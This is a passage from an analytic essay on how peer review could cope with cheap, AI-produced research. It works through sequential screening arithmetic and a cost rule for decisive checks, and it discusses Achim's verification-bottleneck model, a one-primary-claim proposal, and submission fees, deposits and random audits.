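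| Specialist's reading | Highest | An error of reasoning, or an old result | Faults in records the specialist did not see |

In *SE Journals in 2036*, editors of six software engineering journals propose automated checks before expert review (Menzies, Avgeriou et al., 2026). They write as if looking back from 2036, and in the system they imagine, a submission must first "compile", meaning that its analysis scripts run in a standard environment. Software then extracts the claimed contribution and flags mismatches, and only papers that pass these stages reach an expert. The proposal has not been tested, but current practice can be arbitrary. In 2025 the *Journal of Systems and Software* began to reject any paper that still lacked enough reviewers after 20 invitations.

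### Two checks on the same thousand claims

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 claims were true, and the first check passed 9 of those along with about 50 false ones. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will pass 90% of the remaining true claims and 5% of the false ones, leaving about 8 true and 2.5 false. About 77% of the claims that pass both checks would then be true. The second check examines only about 59 claims, so it could cost about 17 times as much per claim as the first without costing more in total.

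Independence does most of the work here. If the second check errs on exactly the same claims as the first, it removes nothing.

| After which checks | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check only | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| A second, independent check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| A second check that passes 95% of the remaining true claims and 30% of the remaining false ones | 8.6 | 15 | 37% |
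| A second check with identical errors | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Two AI reviewers are probably only partly independent, since their criticisms overlap more than people's do. An organiser can measure the overlap by planting false claims and counting how many of those that get past the first reviewer also get past the second. If each reviewer misses 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, that share would be about 5%. The test needs many planted claims, because only about 50 in 1,000 would get past the first reviewer.

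### When a decisive check is worth its cost

Some checks nearly settle whether a claim is true, such as running a proof checker on a vetted statement or replicating a result in several good laboratories. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the loss from ignoring it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false.

Without the check, a decision-maker who ignores the claim expects to lose p·B, and one who acts on it expects to lose (1−p)·L. The better choice loses the smaller of these amounts. A decisive check removes that loss, so it is worth buying when its cost c is lower:

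min(p·B, (1−p)·L) > c

Suppose B = 100, L = 1,000 and c = 10, in any common unit. At p = 0.15, the expected loss is 15 from ignoring the claim and 850 from acting on it. The smaller loss exceeds c, so the check is worth doing. At p = 0.05, the expected loss from ignoring the claim is 5, which is less than c, so the decision-maker should ignore the claim without checking it. With these values, the check is worth doing whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.99.

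Preliminary screening helps by moving claims into that range. At the original base rate of 1%, none of the 1,000 claims justifies a decisive check, and ignoring them all loses 10 true claims at 100 each, or 1,000. If the experts check only the 59 that pass the first screen, the checks take 585 and missing one true claim loses another 100, for a total of 685. A second independent screen reduces the total to about 296, not counting the resources used by the screens. The second screen is worth running if it takes up to about 6.7 per claim it examines.

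Claims that pass both screens should still get the decisive check. Acting on a claim is better than ignoring it only when p exceeds L/(B+L), which is 91% here, and these claims have reached only 77%. A weaker check that could neither raise p above 91% nor lead to a further check would have no value, because its result would not change what anyone does.

The rule assumes that experts can always do one more worthwhile check. When their hours are fixed, c should include the value of the check they would otherwise have done. B and L depend on who is deciding. A hospital that acts on a false claim about a drug may harm patients, while another laboratory may lose a week of work.

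### Claims without a precedent

The rule needs a value for p, but nobody has a good one for the most surprising claims. People forecasting a replication know how strong the original evidence was, but forecasters lack that information when nobody has tested the hypothesis before. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 participants could forecast the results for 22 new hypotheses from a US defence research programme. The finding is a reason for caution, though the sample was small and surveys of experts have predicted new results successfully elsewhere.

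A rough estimate of p is sometimes good enough. Suppose a screener puts a new material's chance of being a real superconductor between 1% and 10%. With the costs above, neither end of that range clearly justifies the decisive check. After the claim passes the cheaper example check, the range becomes 15% to 67%, and both ends justify the decisive check. If the starting range had been 0.1% to 10%, the updated range would be about 2% to 67%, and the decision would still depend on a guess. Running another cheap, independent check would then be more useful than arguing over the prior.

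A breakthrough also has a large B, which lowers the threshold. If ignoring a true claim would lose 10,000 instead of 100, a probability just over 0.1% justifies spending 10 on a check. But authors choose how much to claim, and a screener who raises B for grander claims without lowering p will spend most of the budget on the wildest claims. Experts can at least write down their estimates of p before each check and later use the Brier score to measure how accurate they were.

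### The verification bottleneck

In these calculations, the supply of expert time does not depend on the quality of the claims. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses an economic model in which it does to examine what happens to peer review as research becomes cheaper to produce.

The model has three groups. Researchers know the quality of their projects and choose a scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate to make the submission. An editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces how deep a review each scope will receive. Reviewers volunteer their time according to how much verified knowledge an average hour of reviewing produces.

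Scope helps the editor to find good work as long as weak researchers find ambitious projects too costly to imitate. A weak researcher stays with a modest project when:

gain from the deeper review ≤ extra cost of producing the larger project

Suppose a deeper review is worth 6 units more to the weak researcher than a shallower one, but the larger project needed to get it takes 8 units more effort. The weak researcher then has no reason to imitate the strong one. If AI cuts the extra effort to 2 units, imitation becomes worthwhile. To prevent this, the editor can require even larger projects, which reviewers then have to read, or reduce the difference between the reviews until the deeper one is worth at most 2 units more to the weak researcher.

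Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget provides. The editor's best response also gives strong work less scrutiny than its scientific value warrants, to make imitating it less attractive, and gives weak work more than its value warrants.

The main theorem is that, beyond some level of technology, further cost reductions never increase the amount of verified knowledge or the time reviewers volunteer, and may reduce both. When an hour of review yields less verified knowledge, reviewers volunteer fewer hours, which increases the loss. If the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, and 1% more reviewer time would yield 0.5% more verified knowledge, the loss is a third larger than it would be if reviewers kept their hours the same. The decline can stop if the editor stops distinguishing between researchers. Under some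 additional conditions, verified knowledge and reviewer time both keep falling.

These effects don't require more submissions, because the number of researchers in the model is fixed. If the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce either quantity. The harm comes from the editor losing a signal of quality, which fits the reversal Kusumegi and colleagues found in writing.

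The model does not estimate where the threshold lies, so we cannot use it to determine whether any field has crossed it. It also assumes that authors know how good their work is, which is doubtful for people who submit an agent's paper without understanding it. Achim cites industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled in that time, so the total number accepted did not fall.

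The main theorem holds the effort of checking constant, but AI can reduce that too. Achim shows in a separate result that better checking technology, or better information before review, never lowers verified knowledge or the supply of reviewers' time and can raise both. So whether peer review improves depends on how fast checking advances compared with production. Making research easier to produce also saves resources, so society could be better off overall even with less verified knowledge.

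### One primary claim and a plan to verify it

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes that authors make their claims easier to check by naming one primary claim per paper and attaching a plan for verifying it. A paper would receive a full review only if a quick first check found that this claim points to specific code, data or proofs.

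They measure the strain on a conference or journal as verification pressure:

verification pressure = claims × cost of decisive evidence per claim / checking capacity

If 1,000 claims each need 20 hours and reviewers have 5,000 hours, the pressure (hours needed divided by hours available) is 4, and reviewers can properly check one claim in four. They judge the rest by signals that are quicker to check, such as benchmark scores and apparent technical depth. In the model, authors then put less effort into being right and more into those signals. They may stop putting any effort into being right if the signals are rewarded enough, even at a conference whose past papers were excellent.

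The formula shows why a single primary claim helps. A paper with ten loosely connected claims adds ten to the queue, and reviewers may verify none of them well. For the hypothetical catalyst, the primary claim could be that it doubles the yield at normal pressure. The plan could specify three new batches, how to measure yield, and what result would count as failure.

Authors might name a safe primary claim and advertise a bolder one. Something similar happened in OpenAI's October release, where the Lean code for about 13% of the formalised theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. To prevent this, the primary claim should have to match the title, the abstract and any press release. An exploratory paper may not have a single claim worth naming, and requiring one would encourage the overclaiming the rule is meant to reduce.

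You et al. make a theoretical argument and did not test the scheme. They acknowledge that higher barriers to entry can protect established researchers and suppress risky ideas. Requiring evidence is fairer than requiring a reputation, but it still favours people who can afford to prepare the evidence.

### Who should pay for the checking

An agent's operator can record every run almost automatically, while an outsider may spend days reconstructing a missing record, so the operator should supply the logs, the code and a count of the attempts as a condition of submission. The operator's work then grows with the number of experiments it runs. Some fields need exceptions for private data, but a paper without records should still receive less credit than one with them.

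Submission limits, like arXiv's monthly cap, ration expert attention without charging a fee. But they treat good and bad papers alike, and an operator with many co-authors can get around the limit by spreading papers among them. If each paper contains only one claim, a limit at least makes authors choose which results they most want examined.

Flat fees have a similar weakness. In the model, they affect who submits but don't help separate strong submissions from weak ones. A fee that rises with scope can, because it replaces the production cost that AI has removed. Achim cites a census in which 22.6% of 500 economics journals charged for submission, with a median fee of $143 among those that did. A company would hardly notice that amount, but an unfunded researcher might not be able to pay it.

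A refundable deposit looks fairer, since authors get their money back if their work is sound. They should forfeit it for misreporting, such as numbers that contradict the logs, and not for an honest result that later fails. If they lost $1,000 whenever a claim failed, an operator whose claims are true 5% of the time would expect to lose $950 per claim, and a laboratory with a 90% success rate would expect to lose $100. But a bold claim with a 15% chance of being true would have an expected loss of $850, even though such a claim can be well worth checking under the decision rule. Authors without funds would still need a waiver, because they would have to pay the deposit up front.

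The researchers who most need such protection may also have gained the most from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting a language model was associated with a rise in output of 43% to 89%, depending on the repository, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the rise was 24% to 46%. Part of the gain probably comes from AI making it easier to write in a second language. Caps, fees and a return to judging papers by institution would undo some of that gain.

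Authors should not have to pay for the decisive check either. The median full reproduction of an ICML paper cost about $8,900, which is more than many academics can afford, and the benefit goes to everyone who might have relied on the result. Funders and the companies that intend to use a finding are better placed to pay. Achim also analyses a market in which researchers buy reviewers' time. This market performs well in theory, but paying by the hour or by the report does not reward careful reviewing.

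Random audits can cover part of what remains. You et al. suggest thoroughly checking a small random share of accepted papers, so that a result that fails scrutiny becomes a liability for its authors. If auditors examine one paper in 20, the penalty for exaggeration must be more than 20 times the gain to deter it. An operator with no reputation to lose may ignore the threat unless it also has a deposit at stake.

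Rejected claims need audits too, because otherwise nobody learns what the screen is discarding. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated experiments at the extremes and two chosen at random from the middle, because traders would have had no reason to bet on the middle ones if none could be picked. A screen that learns from past results likewise needs outcomes for claims it would have rejected.

Purely random audits are an expensive way to find breakthroughs that were wrongly rejected. In the running example, the first check rejects about 941 claims, one of which is true. An auditor who examines 100 of them at random has about an 11% chance of finding it. At the earlier price of 10 each, those audits cost 1,000, more than the rest of the process. If all 100 are false, up to 3% of the rejected claims, or about 28, could still plausibly be true.

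It would be more efficient to sample rejected claims more heavily where two checks disagreed or where the claim would matter most if true, while leaving every rejected claim some chance of selection. Organisers can also plant unpublished results they know to be correct and count how many the screen rejects. Menzies and colleagues suggest a lottery for papers that score below the threshold for automatic review, with better odds for higher scores. The lottery would also audit the screen if the journal tracked how the selected papers fared, and it would give authors without money or a famous employer some chance of reaching an expert.
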